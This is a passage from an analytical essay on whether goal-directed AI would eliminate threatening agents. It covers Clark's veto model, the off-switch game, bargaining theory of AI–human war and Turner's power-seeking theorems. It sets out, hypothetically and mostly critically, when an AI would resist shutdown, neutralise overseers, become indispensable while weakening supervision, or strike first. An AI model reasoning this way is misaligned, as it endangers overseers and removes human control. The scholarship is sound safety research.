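2. The system has a model of the threatening agent. It must represent the engineer as someone who might shut it down, and predict what the engineer will do.
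3. The system has a means of removal available, such as access to the engineer's account.
4. Removal beats every alternative, including doing nothing about the threat.

A long-lasting goal alone doesn't satisfy the opening condition. In *The Veto Variable*, a preprint on human override of AI systems, Clark (2026) points out that an agent can sometimes delegate a goal, or start an irreversible process that no longer needs the agent. Suppose the stadium builder has signed binding contracts for the rest of the work. Switching it off tonight wouldn't stop the stadium from being built, even though its goal is three years away.

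Writers who argue for catastrophe usually defend the first three conditions at length, and these are fairly plausible for a superintelligence with long-term goals. They say less about the comparison with alternatives. Arithmetic shows how much the result of that comparison depends on facts other than the goal.

### Comparing the options

Suppose the stadium builder maximises expected utility. A finished stadium is worth 100 to it. There is a 20% chance that the residents' association will get a court to halt the project, which would leave the builder with 0. The builder has three options.

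The builder can comply, which means carrying on with the work and accepting any court decision. It can persuade the residents that the traffic will be tolerable, which lowers its payoff by 5 and halves the risk. Or it can break into the association's accounts so that the association can't pay its lawyer. The break-in lowers the builder's payoff by 3 and works with probability p. If it fails, the police stop the project and the builder gets 0.

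- Complying: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Persuading: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85
- Removing: p × 100 − 3

Removal beats complying if p exceeds 0.83, and beats persuasion as well if p exceeds 0.88. At p = 0.95 removal yields 92, so the builder should break in. Suppose the builder's goal also counts harm to the residents as a loss of 10, whether or not the break-in works. Removal at p = 0.95 then yields 82, which is worse than persuasion. Removal would be the better choice only if p exceeded 0.98. If the harm counted as a loss of 12 or more, even a break-in that was certain to work would be no better than persuasion.

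The required success rate also depends on how likely the interference is. In the table, persuasion again costs 5 and halves the risk, except in the last row, where it does not reduce the risk. The builder gives no weight to harm.

| Chance of interference | Complying | Persuading | Removal wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 92.5 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 80 | 85 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 40 | 65 | 0.68 |
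| 100%, and persuasion fails | 0 | −5 | 0.03 |

Omohundro's roboticist belongs in the last row. The roboticist will certainly unplug the robot and can't be talked out of it, so the robot has nothing to lose, and even a 4% chance of killing them is worth taking. The story is convincing largely because it leaves out the robot's other options. If the robot could copy itself elsewhere, at a loss of 10 and with only a 5% chance of losing everything, that option would be worth 85. Killing the roboticist would then again need a success rate above 88% to be the better choice.

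MIRI's argument instead changes the value of removal. If there is an "easy way" to eliminate all rivals, p is close to 1 and the cost is close to 0, so removal yields nearly 100. Any alternative that leaves some risk or costs something will then score lower, unless the goal counts the harm of removal heavily enough. In the original example, where persuasion yields 85, subtracting more than 15 for that harm would make removal the worse option. MIRI's conclusion therefore requires a system that is greatly superior to its rivals and has a goal that gives little weight to people. MIRI argues for these two conditions separately, and a system could have a goal without meeting either.

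### Four responses with four prices

Clark turns the same comparison into a general model. He uses "veto" to mean people's standing power to change or end an agent's goal. The veto reduces what the agent can expect to achieve by a discount d, the probability that people use it multiplied by the loss if they do. In the stadium example, d is 0.2 × 100 = 20.

Clark's agent can respond in four ways. Compliance means accepting the discount. Indispensability means becoming so useful that people hesitate to intervene, as the builder might if only it understood how the roof was braced. Influence changes the reasons people have for intervening, and removal reduces their ability to intervene at all. With his symbols changed slightly to match the example, the gain from a response compared with compliance is:

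R = pΔ − c − b(d′ − d)

Here p is the chance that the response works, and Δ is the part of the discount it recovers if it does. The value lost by trying is c, b is the chance that the response provokes an intervention, and d′ is the loss if that happens. For the break-in at p = 0.95, R = 0.95 × 20 − 3 − 0.05 × (100 − 20) = 12, which is the difference between 92 and 80. For persuasion, R = 5.

The stadium example left out what the threatening agent contributes. People supply an AI with electricity, hardware, maintenance and money, and successfully removing them would end that supply. If the lost inputs are worth S, removal recovers only d − S. Suppose the residents' association also runs the only quarry nearby, and the builder would lose 8 without it. The gain from the break-in then falls from 12 to 4.4, slightly less than the gain from persuasion. If the quarry were worth 25, even a free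 break-in certain to work would leave the builder with 75, compared with 80 from complying.

So people can make removal unattractive by being likely to detect it, by responding severely, and by staying necessary. Clark doesn't think they can rely on this. A more capable agent needs people less, and severe punishment doesn't deter an agent that is almost certain to succeed. What the agent does need comes mostly from humanity at large, so this need protects the few operators who hold the off switch much less than everyone else. In the model, the agent also compares its options only once, but an agent could spend years making itself indispensable and weakening its supervision, then remove people when it had less to lose. MIRI similarly expects that a superintelligence would make itself "indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively".

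Clark checks the model against employees, companies and state contractors, whose principals can also overrule or replace them. These agents almost never remove their principals, but they often lobby, capture their regulators, withhold useful information and become too important to fail. Clark takes this as a warning that, if the comparison holds for AI, the usual danger would be an AI that leaves people formally in charge but makes sure they never use their power. This could be disastrous even if the AI never removed anyone.

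Clark also doubts that a benevolent goal would be enough to protect the people in charge. An AI whose goal was human welfare couldn't achieve it by killing everyone, but it could neutralise a few overseers. He puts the number of people at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Suppose the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, and the total is 100. Taking away all the welfare of those 20,000 people would lower the total by about 0.00025, far less than the loss of 10 that changed the stadium builder's mind. This result depends on adding up welfare in this way. A goal that forbade manipulating or attacking an overseer, whatever the benefits, would avoid the problem, as would one that counted everybody's loss of control over the AI.

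Clark says explicitly that he has established an incentive but not predicted an action, and that "the argument is silent on which response wins". His calculation also requires an agent with complete and transitive preferences, so it doesn't cover the agents with incomplete preferences that Thornley has proposed to keep AI systems shutdownable.

### When the agent would rather leave the switch alone

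So far the threatening agent has only reduced the system's chance of success, but a person who can switch the system off may also know something useful to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

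Suppose the stadium builder works for its client in this way and plans to pour the foundations tonight. Only the client knows what this is worth to them. The builder estimates an 80% chance that it is worth 100 and a 20% chance that it is worth −50, perhaps because the client has heard about a burial site.

- Pouring at once: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70
- Switching itself off: 0
- Asking first: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

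Asking is worth 10 more than pouring, because the client will stop the builder exactly when pouring would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, a robot of this kind never does better by disabling its off switch. If the robot is also unsure whether its plan is good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch alone.

Whether the robot should defer depends on both its own uncertainty and the human's judgement. If the client makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in either direction, asking is worth 71, which is barely better than pouring at once. Above an error rate of about 11%, the builder should bypass the client. If the builder were certain that pouring was worth 100, any chance of the client getting it wrong would make asking the worse option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car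 taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's utilities from it, similarly shows that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone.

None of this helps the roboticist, because the chess robot isn't trying to do what the roboticist wants and has no doubt that it should win at chess. If it were unsure about something else, such as whether a draw counts as half a win, it would defer to the roboticist only if the decision to unplug it were evidence about the answer. The off-switch game shows that having a goal doesn't determine how an agent will treat someone who can stop it, since an agent could have the goal of serving that person's interests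 while being unsure what they are.

Clark adds that an agent can be certain of its goal and still benefit from supervision. A builder that knows it sometimes miscalculates loads has a reason to keep the engineer who catches its mistakes, even though the engineer can switch it off. If the engineer prevents more losses than they cause, the discount becomes negative, meaning the builder is better off with the veto. This protection weakens as the system makes fewer mistakes. Clark still conjectures that most AI systems will treat their goals as settled, partly because current training optimises behaviour against fixed measures of reward, but he acknowledges that this is disputed.

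### Bargaining instead of fighting

When two parties want incompatible things and each can hurt the other, they usually have a reason to make a deal. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. In this theory, two sides want the same pot of resources, and the winner of a war gets the whole pot, but the war destroys part of it.

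If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.4 of the pot from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both of them than war. If their chances are instead 30% and 70%, they can expect 0.24 and 0.56, which still leaves 0.2 of the pot to bargain over. An AI with a conflicting goal would therefore usually do better to accept a share than to attack, even if it cared nothing about people.

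Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between people and AI systems would be relatively likely, because the conditions for a deal may not hold. The two sides might disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split can give both that much. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Nobody has fought such a war before, and either side may also bluff.

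A deal can fail if the odds of winning a war are changing, even when both sides agree on those odds. Suppose people would have a 90% chance of winning this year but only 10% next year. The pot is worth 1 each year, and a war destroys a fifth of it, leaving the winner with the rest in both years. By fighting now, people can expect 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, they can get at most the whole pot this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.72 from war, so it would leave them at most 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28, and people do better by attacking now. The AI can also work this out, which gives it a reason to strike first.

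This is a stronger argument for removing a threat than the chess robot example, because it considers the possibility of a deal and explains why two parties who would both prefer one might be unable to make it. The off switch could be an example. Goldstein notes that if an AI agrees to let people keep an off switch, the agreement makes the AI weaker, so it can't be sure that people will stick to the rest of the bargain. But the fighting in his model comes from uncertainty and shifts in power. The same two parties with the same goals could live in peace if their strengths were stable and easy to measure, so he suggests monitoring AI capabilities more carefully and capping their growth.

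### When overpowering pays more than trade

Goldstein sets aside AI systems that are vastly stronger than people. The stronger side loses less in a war as the gap in strength grows, and he compares the extreme case to "humans who step on ant-hills". MIRI is most concerned about these vastly stronger systems, and it rejects the hope that trade with them would keep people alive.

That hope usually relies on comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 designs or 100 concrete slabs in a day, while a group of people can produce either 1 design or 50 slabs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole design for each slab it makes, while the people give up only a fiftieth of one. If the AI gives the people half a design for each slab, both sides gain.

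MIRI accepts that a superior agent can do better by trading with a weaker one than by leaving it alone, but replies that this doesn't show trading is better than taking everything. If trade with people gives the AI 5 units of resources a year, and the land and energy they use would give it 50, then it gains by overpowering them as long as doing so uses fewer than 45 units a year. MIRI's example is that after people invented the automobile, they replaced their horses instead of continuing to trade with them, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

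The reply succeeds against the claim that comparative advantage guarantees human survival. The example is less apt as an argument for threat removal, because nobody got rid of horses for fear that they would build a rival. It illustrates how a party can lose its protection when it stops being useful. People facing a superintelligence could be in a worse position, since they might be equally useless to it and still able to build a competitor. In Clark's terms, S would be close to zero while d was not. Whether the AI would then do better to remove people than to leave them alive but unable to build anything dangerous would depend on the resources needed to guard them, the value of what they used, and any weight its goal gave to their lives.

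### What a goal alone provides

In the stadium example, the goal makes a finished stadium worth 100 and a halted one worth 0, so the builder is better off when interference is less likely, other things being equal. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% with no other loss raises its expected utility from 80 to 90. Lower risk would also help with any other goal that needed the builder to keep working, provided that the builder gained nothing from the intervention. This is a reason to reduce threats, and the builder has the same reason to move the site off a flood plain, but it doesn't determine whether the builder should bribe the residents, listen to them or ruin them. If no available action would gain more than it lost, the builder has to live with the risk. As Clark notes, the risk lowers the builder's expected utility without giving it a plan.

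To conclude that a system with a goal would eliminate anyone, the argument must also assume that the system can probably succeed, that it would lose little by doing so, and that no easier response would work as well. MIRI assumes all three about a superintelligence, and in that case the conclusion may be right. But two systems with the same goal can differ on all three, so evidence that a system has a goal is not by itself evidence that it would remove the people who threaten it.

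## How many goals make removing threats worthwhile

People who expect a capable AI to remove threats often add that it hardly matters what the AI wants. Interference would hinder counting sand as much as building stadiums, they argue, so almost any goal would give the AI a reason to deal with whoever might interfere. Testing this claim about the proportion of goals requires choosing a range of possible goals and a way to weight them, and the result depends heavily on both choices.

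### Four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known theorem of this kind. Rohin Shah, who argued that coherence alone doesn't make a system goal-directed, co-wrote the paper.

Suppose an agent can shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can move permanently to a city with a new stadium, one with a new library, or one with a new car park. A reward function gives each of the four end states, including shutdown, a number, and the agent chooses the state with the highest number. If the numbers are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent shuts down in one case in four and carries on in the other three.

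It doesn't matter which distribution the numbers come from. Any four different numbers, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and carrying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after another, then at least as many shufflings of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. Since shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, most reward functions in this sense favour staying on.

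The theorem has a matching definition of power. If an agent in state s values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now, its power in s is:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect by acting optimally from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over reward functions. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward r at every step, so V* is r / (1 − γ) and the formula reduces to the average value of r. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, that average is 0.5. An agent that keeps running can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75. It therefore has more power, meaning that it does better on average across the reward functions it might have.

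In his thesis, Turner (2022) extended the results from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures. The small case suggests why this is possible, since an agent that always went to the second-best end state, or even the worst, would also shut down only one time in four. The result is robust, but it depends on the number of end states on each side and only slightly on the agent's skill at pursuing a goal.

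### Staying on without attacking anyone

In the small case, nobody can switch the agent off, so there is no threat to remove. Suppose the city also has an engineer with an off switch. The agent can shut down. It can persuade the engineer to leave it running, then choose the stadium, the library or the car park. Or it can kill the engineer and choose one of the same three projects in a city without the engineer. That makes seven end states. If their rewards are independent, the agent stays on in six cases out of seven but kills the engineer in only three.

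If the engineer had been blocking six further projects, killing the engineer would lead to nine of thirteen end states, and the agent would kill in about 69% of cases. Both versions are compatible with the theorem. How often removal is best depends on which outcomes it makes possible that peaceful methods don't.

Turner and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. Resistance to shutdown explains why people can't easily stop a system that is already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try in the first place. More power, as the theorem defines it, would also help an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales.

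Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on the situation. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would agree to any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and none has any reason to disempower the rest. Tarsney expects one agent's power to at least partly reduce others' when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which is the case that worries people about AI. He leaves it to future work to determine when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

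### What a count leaves out

Thorstad shows that the count is easy to change. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the agent's other options are still the stadium, the library and the car park. If rewards are independent, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland three times out of four, so most agents now prefer to enter Dreamland.

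If that conclusion is right, developers could easily remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sensible agent would see counting sheep in nine ways as much the same as being off. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original result also relied on that number. A defender could answer that the world holds more variety for an agent that keeps acting, and that goals are usually about that variety. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents have, and the theorem was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

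The number of reward functions of a given kind also doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and with blackmail and murder added to the options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky to be law-abiding, because neither his upbringing nor an AI's training shuffles values at random.

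Training could make shutdown avoidance either rarer or more common than the count suggests. Developers who reward a system for stopping when asked might get one that nearly always stops. Developers who reward only finished projects might get one that resists more often than three times in four. Clark notes that Turner has himself argued that reward isn't what trained systems optimise, which is a further reason for caution about moving from optimal policies to trained ones. (Some later theorems deal with goals that are compatible with a system's training, which is closer to the question.)

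Thorstad also suggests, less convincingly, that a superintelligence with imperfect training would still learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a system might understand why people object to being disempowered and not care. Thorstad's example is a good objection to inferring bad values from a count of goals, but it gives no independent reason to expect good values.

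### Agents with random goals

One can also take the claim about ignorance literally and ask what an agent with random goals would do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who gets her desires at random. Using standard decision theory, he finds that she is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to her choosing what promotes it. Sia's desires may concern a world she is no longer in, so they can be satisfied even if she doesn't survive.

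These biases may be very small. A commenter asked Gallow whether a preference for leaving less to chance would make Sia inclined to eliminate other agents, since they make the world less predictable. Gallow first explained that Sia is biased towards one of N options if the probability that she takes it is greater than 1/N. With four options, 26% would be enough. Trying to eliminate another agent also leaves something to chance, so the same bias could count against it.

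The biases can also conflict. Sia has one plan available if she shuts down and three if she carries on. If random desires are equally likely to favour each plan, she carries on three times out of four, as in the small case above. But plans that postpone decisions may leave more to chance. A gamble averages good outcomes with bad ones, so it is less often the best option under random desires. Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in such a decision.

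Gallow's results depend on how he samples desires. He lets Sia, his hypothetical agent, value each possible world independently of the others, so knowing that she loves a world with ten stadiums doesn't help predict how she values one with eleven. Most goals that people can describe aren't like this. Someone who wants stadiums will probably value similar worlds similarly, and prefer eleven to ten. If agents usually have goals of that kind, resources could be useful to many more of them than his results imply. He acknowledged that critics could object to his sampling, but asked them to say which distribution they would use instead. Anyone who claims that "almost any" goal favours removing threats needs to specify one.

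Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution. His random agents maximise expected utility, and he puts three conditions on how they get their utility functions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's.
- There is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

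He then compares positions by the lotteries an agent could bring about from each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates the claim about survival. A living agent can either do nothing, as a dead one does, or do something else, so being alive offers at least as many lotteries as being dead. He acknowledges that this assumes doing nothing has the same results as being dead, which is an idealisation. In practice, an engineer might spend the night trying to repair an idle stadium builder but go home if it were switched off.

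Most real choices also close some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then predict every choice. In one of his examples, an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can eliminate one and get each of the other nine with equal probability, or it can keep all ten and raise the probability of one to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. If the agent is easy to please and hates just one outcome, eliminating that outcome is worth 1 to it, while the other option is worth about 0.92. If it is hard to please and likes just one outcome, eliminating another is worth only 0.11, while raising the probability of its favourite is worth 0.25. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goal, but a ranking by power is supposed to predict choices without knowledge of that goal.

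Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position whatever it wanted, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose that near-absolute power is worth 0.95 to an agent and a failed attempt to get it is worth 0. If the agent's current prospects are worth 0.3, it should accept up to a 68% chance of failure. If they are worth 0.9, it should accept only about 5%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to better predict the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than that of an AI in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals. He adds that the exact odds may not matter much for policy, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be alarming.

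### Goals that need the system to keep running

The best reply to Gallow is Clark's argument, which needs no probability distribution over goals because it considers only goals that require the system to keep operating for some time. If someone shuts down a system with such a goal before it has finished, it achieves less of that goal, whether or not most goals are like that. Clark's claim therefore doesn't depend on a general bias towards survival, which Gallow did not find, or on how to sample Sia's desires.

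Clark describes the claim, with all its conditions, as nearly analytic, meaning close to true by definition. The claim doesn't specify how strong the incentive is. Applying it to AI systems in general requires showing that many of them will have goals that depend on their continued operation and that they won't value oversight for catching their mistakes.

How much a system has to lose depends on its patience. Suppose an engineer plans to switch the system off in thirty days, and it would otherwise collect the same reward every day forever. If it values each day's reward at 90% of the previous day's, it loses about 4% of its total value by being shut down. If it values each day's reward at 99% of the previous day's, it loses about 74%. Clark cites theorems by Elliott Thornley in which more patient agents will give up more to control their shutdown buttons. Those agents may try either to prevent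 someone from pressing the button or to get someone to press it, so a more patient agent cares more about shutdown but doesn't always want to stay on.

Clark also excludes goals that can succeed only if people exist and do well. A goal doesn't belong in this group just because it mentions people. An empty world would satisfy "minimise human suffering" and "make sure that no human is ever wronged", and a system that counts smiles might find them easier to produce on something other than human faces. So fewer goals rule out removing people than sound friendly to them.

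Some threatening agents want to change a system's goal and leave it running. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require the system to resist this. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but dropping a goal isn't itself such a failure, because the agent no longer has the goal. Those who think a rational system would resist can reply that an agent deciding whether to accept the change still has its old goal and can foresee that nobody will achieve it. That gives the agent some reason to refuse, but accepting might not be a mistake.

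### How much power an agent would seek

Even if power would help with almost every goal, agents might not seek much of it. Thorstad adds a third claim to Goal Realization (power would help) and Goal Pursuit (agents would seek it). This claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

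Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does hope to be paid every month, so he pursues money to some degree. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. This is partly because they would fail, but he thinks most people wouldn't want to rule the world anyway.

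A defender would say the comparison is unfair, because a misaligned AI (one whose goals people wouldn't want it to have) may lack those scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. For the argument to work, the AI must either give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people (which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting) or care so much about something else that achievable gains outweigh that harm (rapid swamping).

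Thorstad doubts that either is likely, partly because language models understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence with this goal, it would consider infecting all living humans. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. When he asked about a game that rewards players for opening chests, it rejected just hoarding the keys.

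These answers are weak evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, and Thorstad called it far from the best model available. He also asked it directly about a monstrous plan, which is easier to reject than one that emerges step by step during a long task. The answers count against the idea that an AI must take an instruction as literally as the AI in Russell's example does, but they don't establish what a system would do if it had the means to act and something to gain.

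### More than what?

Bostrom claims that extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal, and that eliminating potential threats would too where possible. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin treats every claim that an action promotes a goal as a comparison between that action and a particular alternative. This avoids a problem with saying that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing plainly promotes his goal, but that definition implies it doesn't, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

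An AI might nearly always do better with extreme resources than with none, but this is dangerous only if it has to choose between the two, which could be prevented by giving every agent a basic income. Similarly, cooking and eating people will help a man called Brett get almost anything he wants better than cooking and eating poison will, but this is a reason to avoid him only if those are likely to be his only options. The dangerous claim is that an AI nearly always does better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, and Sharadin argues that this is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would fail by acquiring a fortune.

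Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. For an agent that wants to count every grain of sand, counting one more grain does this, but getting more money doesn't. This view blocks the argument too easily, since buying steel seemingly wouldn't promote building a stadium either. Its supporters usually combine it with a view about probability, which again raises the question of what to compare.

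Ruining the residents' association may be better for the stadium builder than certain closure, whatever the builder wants to build. But removing a threat is worthwhile only if it is better than every alternative, and it is much harder to show that this holds for almost every goal.

### Bounded and open-ended goals

Bostrom's examples mostly avoid small goals like getting a stick of gum. Calculating the decimals of pi has no natural end, so an agent with that goal can always use another computer. With a bounded goal, such as building one stadium, more resources eventually help very little, though they rarely stop helping altogether. A builder with a 98% chance of success could still raise it to 99.5%, but such a small gain justifies only a small risk.

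Suppose that three builders could each try to seize all the land in a city, and that any builder that failed would shut down without having built anything. The first wants one stadium and has a 98% chance of building it, or 99.5% with all the land. The second values every stadium equally and could build 10 without seizing the land or 1,000 with all of it. The third also wants as many stadiums as possible, but values them at the square root of their number.

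| Goal | Value without the land | Value with the land | Seizing it pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stadium | 0.98 | 0.995 | 98.5% |
| Square root of the number | 3.2 | 31.6 | 10% |
| As many as possible | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Open-ended goals can also outweigh other values. If the second builder counts the harm to residents as a loss of 500, seizing the land is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 51%. If it could build 10,000 stadiums there, a 5.1% chance would be enough. A fixed aversion to harming people protects them less as the possible gains grow, so defenders of the argument are right to worry more about open-ended goals than about other goals.

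Sharadin replies that even an agent with an open-ended goal might prefer to pursue moderate resources. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because a fortune is harder to pursue than a modest income and the attempt can fail in worse ways. This is a good point about an agent with roughly human abilities, but it is weaker against a superintelligence, which might be able to make the attempt easily and safely, and against the second builder, which should gamble even when it will almost certainly fail.

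It is harder to say whether AI systems will have open-ended goals. Sharadin says that Bostrom gives no reason to think most possible goals are open-ended, and counting goals doesn't help. For the single goal of building as many stadiums as possible, there are infinitely many bounded ones, such as building one stadium, building two, and so on. Someone could just as easily make a list in which open-ended goals are more common. Which kind looks typical depends on how the person making the list describes and weights the goals.

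Some defenders say that the burden of proof lies on anyone who expects AI to be safe by default. They compare expecting safe goals to expecting an unexplored planet to match one particular map, which nobody should do without special evidence. Critics object that this reasoning is circular. Safe goals are a tiny share of possible goals only if most of the others are open-ended and concern only outcomes, which is what the argument needed to show. If a large share of possible goals are bounded or forbid certain methods, the comparison fails.

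A coherence argument doesn't remove the circularity, because an agent that wants exactly one stadium can be perfectly coherent. Evidence about how people build and use AI might remove it. Building a stadium by a certain date and within a certain budget is a bounded task, while maximising a company's profits is open-ended. A system can also learn an open-ended goal from training on bounded tasks.

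## The objection that the argument forgets the task

Even if someone found the right way to weight possible goals, and most goal-directed agents then turned out to favour eliminating threatening agents, it wouldn't follow that an AI that builds stadiums would probably do so, because we know something about the stadium builder that isn't true of goal-directed agents in general. This is the central objection in *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a response to the essay that MIRI reposted on LessWrong on 5 August 2025. An earlier version on Substack accused MIRI of equivocation (using one word in two senses), while the LessWrong version treats the problem as a mistake about probability.

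### A million children

The dilution essay opens with an absurd inference about how many children someone its author will meet tomorrow has. The number must be a nonnegative 32-bit integer, a whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647 that a computer can store in a standard format. About 99.95% of those numbers are greater than a million, so the person very probably has more than a million children.

The mistake is to forget that the number counts children. Realistic numbers of children are a tiny fraction of the 32-bit integers. Diagnostic dilution means replacing specific information about a case with a weaker description that it implies, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for the weaker description. In symbols, we know X and want P(A | X), but we work out P(A | Y) instead, where Y is something X implies. Because X implies Y, P(A | X and Y) is the same as P(A | X), so somebody who already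 knows X learns nothing from Y and can only lose information by dropping X.

Dropping X is often harmless. If Bob is a practising doctor, he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe Ozempic, a diabetes drug. That conclusion still holds when we remember that he is a doctor. If Bob is a vet, he can also prescribe medicines, but the same conclusion is false, and we could reach it only by forgetting that he is a vet.

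Suppose a town has 95 doctors and 5 vets, and only the doctors can prescribe Ozempic. Then 95% of the town's prescribers can prescribe it, but none of its vets can. The reasoning looks valid because if all prescribers could prescribe it, the vets could too. But 95% leaves room for a few exceptions, and the vets may be exactly those.

The dilution essay compares this to the fallacy of the undistributed middle. The comparison is fair, even though one commenter objected that the textbook fallacy has a different form, as in "all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs". "Prescriber" can link vets to Ozempic only if one of the premises is about every prescriber, and neither "all vets are prescribers" nor "most prescribers can prescribe Ozempic" is.

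### The same mistake with a stadium

The dilution essay reconstructs MIRI's argument as follows:

1. An AI autonomously builds football stadiums (X).
2. It will show many goal-directed behaviours (Y).
3. By the instrumental convergence thesis, systems that pursue goals often seek to eliminate threatening agents (A).
4. So the stadium-building AI is likely to seek to eliminate threatening agents.

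We get from X to Y by imagining the builder at work. A system that couldn't adapt to failing suppliers, planning disputes and a shortage of money would leave the stand half-built, so a system that finishes it must show a good deal of goal-directed behaviour.

When we imagine the same builder to test A, we find no similar need to eliminate anyone. It can attend the hearings, redraw the east stand, pay for a bus stop and still open the stadium on time. The method that supported Y therefore doesn't support A. The argument instead derives A from a claim about goal-directed systems in general, and no longer uses the fact that this one builds stadiums.

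However, the thought experiment doesn't show that P(A | X) is low. If an action isn't necessary for a task, its probability could be anything below 1. Nearly every stadium builder would use a spreadsheet, for example, even though they don't have to. To put the probability that the builder eliminates anyone at, say, 10%, we would need evidence about how systems that finish such projects treat the people who oppose them.

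The author accepts that the conclusion might be true for technical reasons, and asks only that the argument include them. The dilution essay considers two possible reasons, that the builder has to work under attack and that goal-directed behaviour generalises far beyond the task. It also finds the same mistake in MIRI's remarks about strategising. A system that does something complicated has to strategise, but a claim about strategists in general may not apply to it.

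### How rare the exceptions must be

One commenter worked out how far apart P(A | X) and P(A | Y) can be, assuming only that X implies Y.

1. Every system that is X but not A is also Y but not A. So P(X and not A) ≤ P(Y and not A).
2. Divide both sides by P(Y). The right side becomes P(not A | Y). Since X implies Y, P(X) / P(Y) is P(X | Y), so the left side becomes P(not A | X) × P(X | Y).
3. Divide both sides by P(not A | X), assuming it isn't zero, and write each "not A" probability as 1 minus the probability of A:

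P(X | Y) ≤ (1 − P(A | Y)) / (1 − P(A | X))

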